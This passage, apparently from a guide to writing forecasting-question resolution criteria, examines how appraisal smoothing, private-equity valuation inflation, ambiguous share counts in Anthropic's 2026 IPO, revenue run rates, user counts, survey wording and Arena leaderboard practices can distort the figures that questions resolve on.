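Fund families also valued the same security differently at the same time. The average dispersion across families was 10%, about what two funds reporting $19 and $22 would produce. Within a family it was only 0.3%, probably because each family uses a single valuation committee. A question that asks what a private company's shares are worth "according to mutual fund filings" may therefore have several answers.

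A portfolio's reported value can move smoothly even when the prices of its holdings jump. If managers have a 40% chance of repricing each holding in any quarter, the average wait is 1/0.4 = 2.5 quarters, and a large portfolio follows the smoothing model with *w* = 0.4. If every holding suffers a lasting 30% loss, the chance that a manager reprices a given holding within two quarters is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The portfolio is then reported as down about 19%, while a single holding is reported as down either 0% or 30%. The question about a 20% fall would resolve No for the portfolio but probably Yes for one company.

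That calculation assumes that valuers respond to good and bad news alike, which they may not. Only five of the 59 rounds were at a lower price, perhaps because companies in trouble avoid selling shares. In *Before the Write-Off* (2026), the index company MSCI found a similar imbalance in buyout funds. In companies that were later written off, earnings had fallen a median of 18% from their starting level by the start of the third year, but valuations had hardly moved. The first markdown came about eight quarters after the decline began. In companies that managers later sold at a profit, valuations began to rise after three quarters of growth.

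MSCI grouped the companies by their eventual outcomes, which managers couldn't have known at the time, so some of the eight quarters may reflect reasonable hope of a recovery. Even so, a forecasting question about falling values needs a longer window than one about rising values.

### Valuations while managers raise money

Managers usually start raising their next fund three to six years into the current one, when much of the current fund's performance is still an estimate. *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (Barber and Yasuda, 2015) examined over 800 US funds raised between 1993 and 2009. Buyout managers whose current fund ranked in the top quarter of its age group raised a new fund at 5.7 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. Managers therefore have a strong reason to report high values when they are raising a new fund.

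*How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?*, by Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke, uses the full history of valuations and cash payments for funds backed by CalPERS, California's public pension fund. Across the 761 funds in the sample, valuations were generally cautious, understating later payments to investors by an average of 35%, according to Fortune's *Private equity's fundraising spin* (2013). But valuations rose while managers were raising money, and the increase gradually reversed afterwards. They also jumped in the fourth quarter, when auditors check the accounts.

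A peak in a fund's performance followed by a decline doesn't prove that the manager inflated valuations. The manager might have sold a good investment at a gain and started raising money on the strength of it. Barber and Yasuda tried to separate the two explanations by looking at how much each fund had already sold. Performance peaked most clearly in funds with many sales, which is consistent with managers raising money after successful sales. However, it also peaked in funds with few sales if the manager was small, young or had a weak record, and those funds later had larger and more frequent markdowns.

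Brown and colleagues had the largest sample, with 997 buyout and 1,074 venture funds. Returns slowed after managers raised a new fund but stayed above the stock market's on average. For managers who never raised one, returns rose during the likely fundraising period and then fell below the market's. Since these managers had no successful fundraising date, the researchers assumed one 13 quarters before the fund's last report.

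Managers whose performance dropped after the fundraising date were roughly 8 to 12 percentage points less likely to have raised a new fund. Brown and colleagues conclude that investors detect much of the exaggeration. They also argue that the best managers understate their funds' values so that later bad luck won't make them look dishonest. They think another explanation, that the unsuccessful managers waited too long and then had bad luck, is less likely because waiting is costly.

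Baik (2022), in *Private Equity Valuation Management During Fundraising*, found that while managers with weak reputations were raising money, the ratio of their funds' NAV to their portfolio companies' earnings rose by 18.2%, and the ratio to sales rose by 22.7%. Managers with strong reputations lowered their ratios.

The companies owned by the weaker managers also inflated their earnings, some through accounting choices and others by cutting useful spending or building up inventory to lower the apparent cost of each item. The accounting choices were associated with success in raising money, but the higher ratios were not, apparently because investors found it easier to question a ratio than a company's accounts. Replacing a valuation with reported earnings therefore doesn't necessarily remove the manager's influence.

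### The case against inflation

Hüther (2019), in *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?*, reached a different conclusion by examining investments individually. He studied 2,451 fund-investment pairs from 121 US buyout funds raised between 1996 and 2010 and found no sign that managers inflated the values of individual companies. Around fundraising, only investments made within the previous year had unusually high values, by about 35 percentage points. In funds with weak reputations, the returns on these recent investments dropped afterwards.

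His explanation is that weaker managers take longer to find good companies. They still have a lot of unspent money as fundraising approaches, so they buy in a hurry and pay about 35% too much.

Suppose a fund owns one company whose real value has grown from 100 to 150, and then pays 135 for another that is worth 100. It reports a total of 285 while raising money. When the manager later admits that the second company is worth only 100, the total falls 12% to 250. Someone who sees only the totals might conclude that the manager had inflated the value of the older holding.

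Rushed purchases could also explain part of Baik's result, because an overpriced company raises a fund's average ratio of value to earnings even if the manager changes no assumptions. But rushed purchases don't explain why companies already in the fund would inflate their earnings. They also don't easily explain the peaks that Barber and Yasuda found in funds with few sales, unless those funds had bought in a hurry.

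The results are therefore largely compatible. Most managers value their holdings cautiously, and a minority with weak records and little to show investors probably exaggerate. An average can hide both patterns. If 80% of funds understate by 5% and 20% overstate by 15%, the average error is only −1%. Bad late purchases also explain part of the apparent exaggeration in fund totals, but how much is still uncertain, and most of the data predate the 2009 accounting change.

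The dispute over whether managers mean to mislead matters less for a forecasting question about one fund than it does for regulators. A company held at an inflated purchase price has an inflated reported value either way.

### Corrections that forecasters can predict

Newer data show that managers still tend to value companies cautiously. MSCI's *When Buyout Marks Meet the Market* (2026) compares valuations with sale prices for buyouts sold between 2012 and 2025. Just under 75% sold for more than their valuation at the start of the quarter of sale, and those had a median gain of only about 2%. Compared with the valuation one quarter earlier, 82% sold for more, and those had a median gain of about 26%. Managers evidently raise a valuation once they know what a buyer is likely to pay.

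MSCI also says that managers undervalue their winners and overvalue their losers. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than the second, since even among companies that returned less than twice the money invested, 67% sold above the earlier valuation. Grouping companies by final return also exaggerates the contrast, because a high sale price raises both that return and the gain over the last valuation. The sample excludes companies that managers haven't been able to sell.

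*Interim Valuations, Predictability, and Outcomes in Private Equity*, by Ercan, Kaplan and Strebulaev, tracks individual investments in 551 US buyout and 275 venture funds (the fund counts are from Klement's *When looking at private investments, the past is prologue*). Investments that had gone longer without a new valuation, or that managers had marked down more often, tended to do worse later, particularly in buyout funds. High interim valuations were also followed by lower returns. An investor could therefore estimate an investment's value better by using its valuation history than by relying on the latest valuation alone.

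Forecasters can do the same, and proper scoring rewards them for it. When the fund in the table reports its first 12% fall, someone who knows the model can predict a further drop of about 7 points next quarter without new information about the companies. A question on next quarter's NAV therefore mostly tests whether forecasters understand the valuer's habits.

### Honest lag and strategic marking

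An honest valuer may be slow to change a valuation because evidence is scarce, companies report late, or one bad quarter might not last. A strategic valuer chooses the number to influence someone else. Waiting fixes much of the honest delay but may do little about strategic valuation, so the distinction matters to a question writer.

If a manager with *w* = 0.4 adds five points to a fund's reported value, undoing the smoothing divides those points by 0.4, which produces an error of 12.5 points. Waiting a quarter or two may not help. According to Barber and Yasuda's summary, valuations in the CalPERS data were still falling three to six years after fundraising.

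Timing is the best clue to whether a lag in valuations is deliberate, because an unintended lag should look much the same whether or not the manager is raising money. Agarwal and colleagues found a different pattern in mutual funds, which attract more money if they finish the year near the top of the rankings. Funds that had been in the top fifth gained an average of 0.49% in the five days after fourth-quarter funding rounds, compared with 0.27% after rounds earlier in the year. Other funds gained only 0.025% after fourth-quarter rounds. Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern.

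Some funds smooth their valuations strategically without exaggerating anything. In *Catering and Return Manipulation in Private Equity*, Jackson, Ling and Naranjo (2023) studied 448 property funds from 2001 to 2019. The funds' valuations reflected about 33% of a move in listed property shares within a year, and only about 40% of that came in the same quarter. If listed property fell 30%, the typical fund would report a fall of about 4% at first and 10% within the year. Some of the gap may reflect real differences, since the funds and the listed companies own different buildings.

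Smoothing was stronger in funds that made up a larger share of their investors' portfolios. Jackson and colleagues argue that managers smooth because the people who invest pension money want steady figures to report. One pension fund's investment chief called the result "phony happiness". These investors have little reason to complain, and the reported values look like those of an honest valuer who updates slowly.

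| Problem | Does waiting help? | What else the criteria can do |
|---|---|---|
| The valuer updates slowly | Yes, if the change lasts | Widen the window |
| The valuer updates only when someone buys shares | Only if a sale happens | Name the sale as the source |
| The manager inflates values to raise money | Not for years, perhaps | Avoid the manager's figures, or dates when the manager is raising money |
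| Investors want steady figures | Partly | Use sale prices or an independent valuer |

### What carries over to forecasting questions

The valuer's incentive to inflate is the private equity problem that applies most directly to forecasting questions. A question writer should ask who benefits if the indicator is high on the day the question resolves, and whether that person can change it. Private equity also suggests that the temptation to inflate is greatest for those with weak records and no verifiable success.

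The same jumps at transactions occur in any figure that stays unchanged until someone has to act on it, such as the headline valuations AI companies get from funding rounds. Forecasting such a figure partly means forecasting whether the transaction will happen before the deadline.

A *w* of 0.4 fits start-up shares in mutual funds reasonably well, but it is no guide to the right value for surveys or benchmarks. Many indicators don't include their own past values at all. If a new model scores 90% on a test, the previous model's 60% doesn't pull that score down, so applying the correction formula would make the figure less accurate.

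Private-equity investors also check what managers tell them. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of over 200 investors, who spent an average of 16 to 26 days examining each fund. Of these investors, 30% used their own estimates of what unsold holdings were worth. A resolver normally just looks up the published figure, so an exaggerated figure that fails to persuade an investor could still decide a question.

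### Resolving on sales instead of appraisals

Resolution criteria for questions about an asset's value should use the price in an arm's-length transaction, meaning a sale between parties with separate interests. *A method for combining transaction- and valuation-based data in a property price index* describes a trade-off between sale prices, which are noisy but right on average, and valuations, which are smooth but late. Suppose a question asks whether an asset's value fell by at least 20%, the true fall is 30%, and the error in each sale price has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. One sale would wrongly show a fall of less than 20% about 16% of the time. The average of four independent sales would do so about 2% of the time.

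The criteria need to define "arm's-length". In a continuation fund deal, a manager moves a company from an old fund into a new one. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, notes that the same manager runs both funds. The criteria can exclude such deals by requiring a buyer that neither the seller nor its manager controls or advises. They should also set a minimum deal size, so that a sale of a few shares doesn't count.

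Fund managers can arrange even a real sale to clear an obvious threshold. Maria Nykyforovych and Gregory Brown examined completed buyouts by 1,038 funds between 1986 and 2018 and found suspiciously many that just broke even, according to George Mason University's *“Loss avoidance” is all the rage in private equity* (2024). A question about whether a fund will sell a company "at a loss" is therefore easier to game than one that sets the threshold at a 20% loss.

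The biggest difficulty with using sale prices is that the company may not be sold, especially if its value has fallen. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of losing a third of its value, and its owners will sell 20% of the time if it does and 60% of the time if it doesn't. If the question resolves No without a sale, the best forecast is 0.50 × 0.20 = 10%. If it is annulled instead, the best forecast is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30) = 25%. Both are well below the company's 50% chance of the loss. Sale prices work best for questions about many companies, or about one whose owners have already committed to selling.

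Where a sale is unlikely, an appraisal may be the only usable source. The headline should then specify the reported value, as in "Will the fund's *reported* NAV fall by more than 20%?", and the window should be long enough for the fall to appear. A lasting 30% fall takes three quarters to show as more than 20% if *w* = 0.4, and five if *w* = 0.2. Since *w* is rarely known precisely, planning for the slower case is safer.

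Smoothing matters less as the window grows. After four quarters at *w* = 0.4, 13% of a lasting change is still missing from the reported value, and after eight quarters less than 2% is. *A Dynamic Model of Private Asset Allocation* (2025) concludes for a similar reason that long-term investors may not need to correct for smoothing. But a longer window also allows later events to decide the question. For example, a question about a fund that was sound in June could resolve Yes because of a crash in November.

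The criteria also have to adjust for cash moving between the fund and its investors. If a fund worth 100 million dollars sells a company for its reported value of 25 million and pays the money to investors, its NAV falls 25% although nobody has lost anything. A workable rule for a fund would be: "Resolves Yes if reported NAV, after adding back payments to investors and subtracting new money from them since March 31, 2027, is more than 20% below its March 31, 2027 level at the end of any quarter up to June 30, 2028, according to reports published by December 31, 2028." Auditors check the fourth-quarter accounts, so a writer who wants an audited figure should name a year-end date.

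## Valuations, revenue and user counts as resolution sources

Many questions about AI companies resolve on a published number, such as a valuation, a year's revenue or a count of users. Each of these has several accepted definitions, and the resulting figures can differ by more than the width of the brackets people are betting on. This is usually a bigger problem than smoothing.

| Figure | Who publishes it, and when | The choice hidden in it |
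|---|---|---|
| Valuation in a funding round | The company or its investors, after each round | Whether to include the new money, and whether all shares are worth the same |
| Stock-market value | Exchanges, data services and the press, every trading day | Which shares to count |
| Recognised revenue | Listed companies, every quarter | Whether to subtract partners' shares |
| Revenue run rate | The company, when it likes | Which month to multiply |
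| Users | The company, when it likes | A week or a month, and which products |
| Business adoption | Statistical agencies and consultancies, from every two weeks to once a year | The survey's wording, and whom it covers |

### Funding rounds and private sales

A private company's valuation usually comes from its latest sale of new shares. The post-money valuation includes the cash raised in that sale, and the pre-money valuation excludes it. The AI company Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so its pre-money valuation was $900 billion. A question on whether investors would value Anthropic at $950 billion or more could resolve either way on that deal if it didn't specify which valuation to use.

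Post-money valuations also tend to be too high, because they are usually calculated by multiplying the price of a new share by the total number of shares, even though new investors often get protections that other shareholders lack. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a start-up, with the right to get that money back first if someone buys the company. The post-money valuation is $1 billion. Suppose also that the start-up is equally likely to sell for $400 million or $1 billion. The investor gets $100 million either way, so the price is fair. But the company is worth only $700 million on average, so the valuation is 43% too high.

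*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, 2020) reports overstatements of about this size. It values each class of shares separately, using the terms in the legal filings of 135 US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The post-money figures averaged 48% above the paper's estimates of fair value, which put 65 of the 135 companies below $1 billion. The estimates depend on a model of how the companies' values might develop, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

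A company can therefore raise its valuation by offering investors better terms. Without the protection in the example, the 10% stake would be worth $70 million and the valuation would be $700 million. This makes the question "Will the company reach a $1 billion valuation?" easy to game.

Employees and early investors also sell existing shares, sometimes in a tender offer, where buyers offer to buy shares from many holders at one price. These sales bring the company no new money, and the shares usually carry fewer protections, so the price can differ from that of a funding round in the same month. On secondary markets, where private shares are sold one deal at a time, prices in July 2026 implied values of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). Almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic shares at the time,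 so a few eager buyers could have raised the price considerably.

A question about a private company's valuation should name the kind of transaction and set a minimum size, for example "a sale of new shares that raises at least $1 billion, at a post-money valuation of at least $1 trillion, as announced by the company". The writer should also decide whether a round counts if all the buyers are the company's suppliers, who may have other reasons to pay a high price.

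### How many shares Anthropic had

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. They were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) put the company's value at that closing price at about $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used the same closing price but put the value at $1.3 trillion.

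The two reports evidently multiplied the price by different numbers of shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the final prospectus supports at least three counts. The prospectus gives 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering. A wholly owned subsidiary holds 847 million of these, which are legally outstanding but don't count under accounting rules. Excluding them leaves 12.37 billion. The "fully diluted" count, which includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, mainly to employees and Amazon, is 18.14 billion.

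| Price | Accounting count (12.37 billion) | Outstanding (13.22 billion) | Fully diluted (18.14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, $83.00 | $1.03 trillion | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| Opening, $111.50 | $1.38 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| Close, $97.17 | $1.20 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* used brackets $250 billion wide, with edges at $1.25 trillion, $1.50 trillion, $1.75 trillion and so on. The nine values in the table fall into five brackets. On the fully diluted count, the valuation at the offer price was only $5 billion above one edge, and a closing price 69 cents lower would have put the valuation below another.

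Polymarket Explorer's *Anthropic IPO Closing Market Cap* reproduces the rule of a closely related contract. The rule multiplies "the number of shares outstanding" by the closing price on the first day of trading, and a value on the boundary between two brackets goes to the higher one. This fixes the price and excludes the fully diluted count. With 13.22 billion shares, the answer is $1.28 trillion, in the bracket from $1.25 trillion to $1.50 trillion. The rule leaves unclear whether to count the subsidiary's 847 million shares, and excluding them would move the answer to the bracket below. Including them is the more natural reading, since the prospectus does so in its main count.

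The choice of source is weaker. The contract relies on the exchange's listing page or, if that doesn't show the figure, on "another reliable source". A resolver could find valuations of both $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion in reputable newspapers. The definition would justify rejecting the higher figure, but only if the resolver checked how each newspaper calculated its number.

Traders seem to have had trouble with the count too. In early November, Polymarket's prices implied a 65.5% chance of a value between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Duprey (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* that the chance of any value above $1.50 trillion was 28% on the morning of the first trading day, down from 89.6% a month earlier. Yet Anthropic had just set its offer price above the planned range of $70 to $78. Duprey attributes the fall to the share count. Based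 on outstanding shares, the price would have had to close near $113, a rise of about 36%, to pass $1.50 trillion.

Some of the fall probably reflected real news. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) reported that several of Anthropic's backers had expected in August that it would seek a valuation of at least $2 trillion, and the offer price was well short of that on any share count. But the bracket from $1.25 trillion to $1.50 trillion rose from 40% to 62% in the final day, which is hard to explain by bad news about the company. Someone who read the 28% as the chance that Anthropic would be "worth $1.5 trillion" would have been misled, because on the fully diluted count it was already worth that at the offer price.

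News reports didn't make the difference clear. Anthropic filed its price range on November 10, and by midday headlines gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion (Cape Fear Advisors, *How to Read an AI Headline*, 2026). The prospectus cover gave no valuation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range*, 2026).

Writing "fully diluted" into the criteria wouldn't have solved the problem, because people disagree about what it includes. Bot Mutiny added employees' options and stock units to the outstanding shares, for a total of about 15.9 billion. At the closing price, that gives a valuation of $1.55 trillion, which falls in yet another bracket. Cape Fear Advisors also included Amazon's notes and several smaller commitments. The count can also depend on the share price. Cape Fear Advisors' total uses the treasury method, which assumes that the company uses the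 money from exercised options to buy back shares. An option to buy at $10 therefore counts as 1 − 10/83 = 0.88 of a share at the offer price and 0.90 at the close.

Outstanding shares are easier to check, but their number also changes. Amazon holds notes that convert into a fixed number of Anthropic shares, and a 12% cap on its ownership delays most of the conversion. About 1.55 billion shares remain to be issued this way. At a share price of $97.17, issuing all of them would raise Anthropic's market value on outstanding shares by $150 billion, or 12%, without anyone paying more for a share.

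For a company that is already listed, the simplest remedy is to ask about the share price, adjusted for any stock split. A question written before the listing can specify which share count to use: "the official Nasdaq closing price on the first day of trading, multiplied by the total number of shares of all classes outstanding after the offering, as stated in the final prospectus, assuming the underwriters do not exercise their option". That option covered another 147 million shares, worth $14 billion at the close. The clause about the option would not have changed the bracket this time, but it could in a closer case.

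### Contracts that run through a listing

Kalshi and Polymarket use different events to resolve "When will Anthropic IPO?", although FutureSearch's guide gives it as an example of a question that is already unambiguous. Kalshi's contract resolves when the company confirms the offering, for instance by setting the price, and Polymarket's resolves when the shares start trading. Armani (2026) found in *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* that in late June, Kalshi's price implied a 60% chance of an IPO by September 30, while Polymarket's implied 21%.

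The difference in wording can't explain much of that gap. The two events are normally one or two business days apart, so both prices could be right only if there was at least a 39% chance that the deadline would fall between them. Armani notes that the platforms have separate users and no arbitrage between them, and less than $500,000 had traded on the two Anthropic markets combined. At least one of the prices was probably wrong. For SpaceX, which listed on June 12, the two platforms' prices had stayed within a point or two of each other for most of the run-up.

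Another Polymarket contract covered whether Anthropic's valuation would "hit (LOW) $600B" by the end of 2026. Polyguana's *Will Anthropic's valuation hit (LOW) $600B by December 31?* reproduces the rule, which relies on daily estimates from Nasdaq Private Market, a trading platform for private shares. Much of the drafting is careful. Later revisions count only if they correct clear errors, and the contract allows until January 4 for missing data and includes a provision for the source shutting down.

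Its main condition, however, is that the valuation "reaches or exceeds the listed amount". Secondary-market prices were around $1.2 trillion, so the valuation exceeded $600 billion from the start. Traders gave Yes a 5% chance in July, so they must have followed the headline, which is about a fall. The text was probably a template shared with contracts about how high the valuation would go. A resolver who followed the criteria literally would have wrongly paid Yes.

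The contract also switches to public market value after a listing, using "total outstanding common shares". Private valuations usually include shares that the company may have to issue later. At Anthropic's offer price, the change in share count alone lowers the value from $1.51 trillion to $1.10 trillion. A contract on a fall to $1.2 trillion could therefore resolve Yes on the first day even if the share price had risen. Criteria that run through a listing should use the same share count before and after, or end the day before trading starts.

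### Recognised revenue and run rates

Recognised revenue is what accounting rules allow a company to count as earned in a given period. A run rate takes revenue from a recent period, often the latest month, and scales it up to a full year. Anthropic disclosed a run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus later showed revenue of $16.2 billion for the first half of the year. A question on whether Anthropic's "annual revenue" would reach $40 billion by June 30 would resolve Yes on the run rate and No on recognised revenue.

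The two figures are compatible because the company was growing so fast. If monthly revenue grows by a factor of *g*, then

run rate / revenue of the last 12 months = 12 / (1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + … + 1/*g*¹¹)

The ratio of run rate to the last 12 months' revenue is 1 with no growth, 1.3 with growth of 5% a month, 1.6 with 10% and 2.3 with 20%. A run rate is more up to date, which helps when the forecast is about current customer spending. But it magnifies anything unusual about the chosen month. A single payment of $500 million adds $6 billion to a run rate if the company counts it as ordinary monthly revenue.

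News reports don't always distinguish run rate from revenue. Quartz gave Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $10 billion, while the prospectus showed $4.6 billion. The gap could come from reporting a year-end run rate as the year's revenue, or from treating sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $30, the developer might report $100 (gross) or $70 (net). Under accounting rules, the choice depends mostly on who controls the service before the customer gets it, but an informal announcement can use either figure.

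FutureSearch recommends resolving on SEC filings (documents that companies submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission) and suggests naming the particular filing. That is good advice for listed companies, but a filing may not state the number. Anthropic's first public registration statement gave its third-quarter revenue only as a ratio, according to an October instalment of Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), which calculated the figure to be about $16.9 billion. The criteria should specify whether the resolver may do such calculations.

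Anthropic's profit is harder to define than its revenue. Stan reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Cape Fear Advisors explain that Anthropic also records Amazon's notes as a debt at their current value and counts any increase in that value as a loss. With about 1.55 billion shares still to be issued, each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.5 billion to the reported loss. The answer to a question on whether Anthropic will report a net profit therefore depends partly on its share price, and a rise in the price makes a profit less likely. Operating income normally excludes such changes, so it is a better indicator of how the business is doing.

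A question about Anthropic's revenue could read: "Resolves Yes if the audited income statement in Anthropic's annual report for 2026 shows revenue of at least $50 billion. Run rates, forecasts and press estimates do not count. If Anthropic files no such report by June 30, 2027, the question resolves No." A newly listed US company normally has 90 days after the end of its financial year to file the report, so the June 30 deadline allows three months for delays.

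OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027, according to Stan, so questions about its revenue before then may have to rely on company statements or leaks. A leaked figure can come from an investor presentation that mixes results with forecasts, and outsiders often can't tell which definition of revenue it uses. A question that has to accept leaks should name the outlets that count and require the report to describe the figure as revenue already earned over a stated period.

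### User counts and selective disclosure

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. These figures can't be compared directly because they cover different periods. Anyone who uses a product in a given week has also used it that month, so OpenAI's monthly count must be at least 1.2 billion. Gemini's average weekly count could range from about 230 million, if each person used the app in only one week of the month, to 1 billion, if everyone used it every week.

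The ratio of monthly to weekly users depends on how regularly people use the product. Suppose 2 billion people each have an independent 25% chance of opening an app in any given week. The weekly count is 500 million, and the count over four weeks is 2 billion × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 1.37 billion. If instead the same 500 million people use it every week and nobody else does, both counts are 500 million. When use is irregular, a company can report a bigger number by switching from weekly to monthly users, even if it has gained no users.

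User counts also depend on which products they include. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion users is for the whole company, while the figure of more than 800 million that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in October 2025 was for ChatGPT. Some of the apparent growth could therefore come from counting more products. A question about "ChatGPT users" should state whether people who reach OpenAI's models through other products count.

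No rule obliges a company to publish these counts on a schedule, so it can wait for a good number. Suppose forecasters think there is a 60% chance that a company will have 1.5 billion weekly users by June. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the company will publish the figure, and if it doesn't, only a 20% chance that it will publish a lower one. The best forecast then depends on what the criteria do with silence:

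| If the company publishes nothing | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| The question resolves No | 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% |
| The platform annuls the question | 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 86% |

Neither figure is the 60% that a reader wants, but resolving No is the better choice because it comes closer and the headline can describe it accurately: "Will the company *report* at least 1.5 billion weekly users by July 31?" Annulment would mostly remove the cases with bad news.

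A separate question on whether the company will publish any weekly count helps readers judge how much it matters if the company publishes nothing. With the same numbers, the forecast for that question would be 56%. An outside estimate, such as one from a firm that tracks app use, can serve as a fallback, but these firms measure samples of devices and may miss people who reach the product through other software. The criteria should accept such an estimate only if they name the firm and the measure in advance.

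### Surveys of business adoption

Surveys avoid some of this problem because the companies selling AI don't choose when the results appear. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses and publishes results every two weeks. Until late 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to ask about use in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably have answered No before the change and Yes after it.

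The published rate rose from about 10% to about 17% when the bureau introduced the new wording. Suppose forecasters had been asked in mid-2025 whether the rate would reach 15% by the following January. A forecaster who correctly expected slow growth would have answered close to 0%, but the question would have resolved Yes because the survey wording changed. As with a revised benchmark, a resolver could convert between the two versions only if the bureau had put both to comparable businesses in the same weeks.

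Other surveys give much higher rates. In the consulting firm McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. That is about five times the Census Bureau's rate, even though the new Census wording also covers all business functions. One likely reason is that McKinsey surveyed about 2,000 people around the world, many of them at large companies, while most businesses in the United States are small.

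Business size can make a large difference to measured adoption, even within a single country. Suppose 95 of every 100 businesses are small and 15% of those use AI, while 80% of the other five do. The share of businesses using AI is 18%. If the five large businesses employ half of all workers, the share of workers whose employer uses AI is 47.5%. Both are reasonable answers to "How widely have businesses adopted AI?", but neither measures how much anyone uses it, because a business counts as using AI even if only one employee uses a chatbot.

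A question on adoption should therefore quote the survey's wording in full and name the table and the population. It should also say what happens if the wording changes, such as "If the bureau changes this wording before the deadline, the question resolves on the last estimate published under the old wording." That estimate will be older than the asker wanted, but it still answers the question people forecast.

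## Leaderboards and benchmarks that interested parties can move

AI companies have far more influence over leaderboards and benchmarks than over how businesses answer a government survey, because the companies decide which models to enter and sometimes pay for the test. Outsiders can also influence a leaderboard if it counts their votes, and a prediction market that resolves on the leaderboard gives them a financial reason to try.

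### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is the best-known leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then reveals the models' names and adds the vote to its records.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rate players of competitive games. It gives each model a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other:

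P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead 51%. Arena's software fits all the scores to the votes together, so the scores depend on one another. If model A has mostly played B, and B then loses many votes to C, A's score falls along with B's, because A's earlier wins were against a model that is now rated lower.

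Luck strongly affects a model's score when it has few votes. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* points. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and at that minimum the standard error is about 11 points. If two models are truly ten points apart and each has 1,000 votes, the weaker one will score higher about a quarter of the time.

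Arena publishes two ranks for each model to show the uncertainty in its scores. The raw rank orders models by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the models' confidence intervals allow, and Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. A forecasting question that resolves on the raw rank will always have a single winner, even when the votes don't show which of the top three models is best.

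### Private tests and unequal data

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how this affects the rankings, combining records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves private models out of the data it publishes, so the team also collected 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. Models sometimes answer that question incorrectly, so the resulting counts are approximate.

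"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private models from Meta on Arena in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over three months. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding, Meta had 43. The paper found no private models from academic labs. A developer could see all its private scores and then release only the model that scored best. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they disclose that Cohere's experience there prompted the study.

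Arena also showed some companies' models to visitors much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the start-up Reka's highest share was 3.3%. Over the whole period, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, and 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

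A developer whose models appear more often on Arena gets more precise scores and learns more about what visitors ask. Knowing what they ask can be valuable because many prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage by training three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and used an AI model to judge the answers. The version with no Arena data beat a Meta model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Training on Arena data therefore made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt but not more knowledgeable. Arena objected that an AI judge's verdicts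 on 500 fixed prompts are not human votes on the live site, and this does limit the result.

In March 2025 the researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other companies' models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

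If a developer enters *N* identical models and publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be above the models' true value, because each score includes random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average gap between the published score and the true value depends only on *N* and the standard deviation of the errors.

| Identical variants | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points, with 1,000 votes each |
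|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
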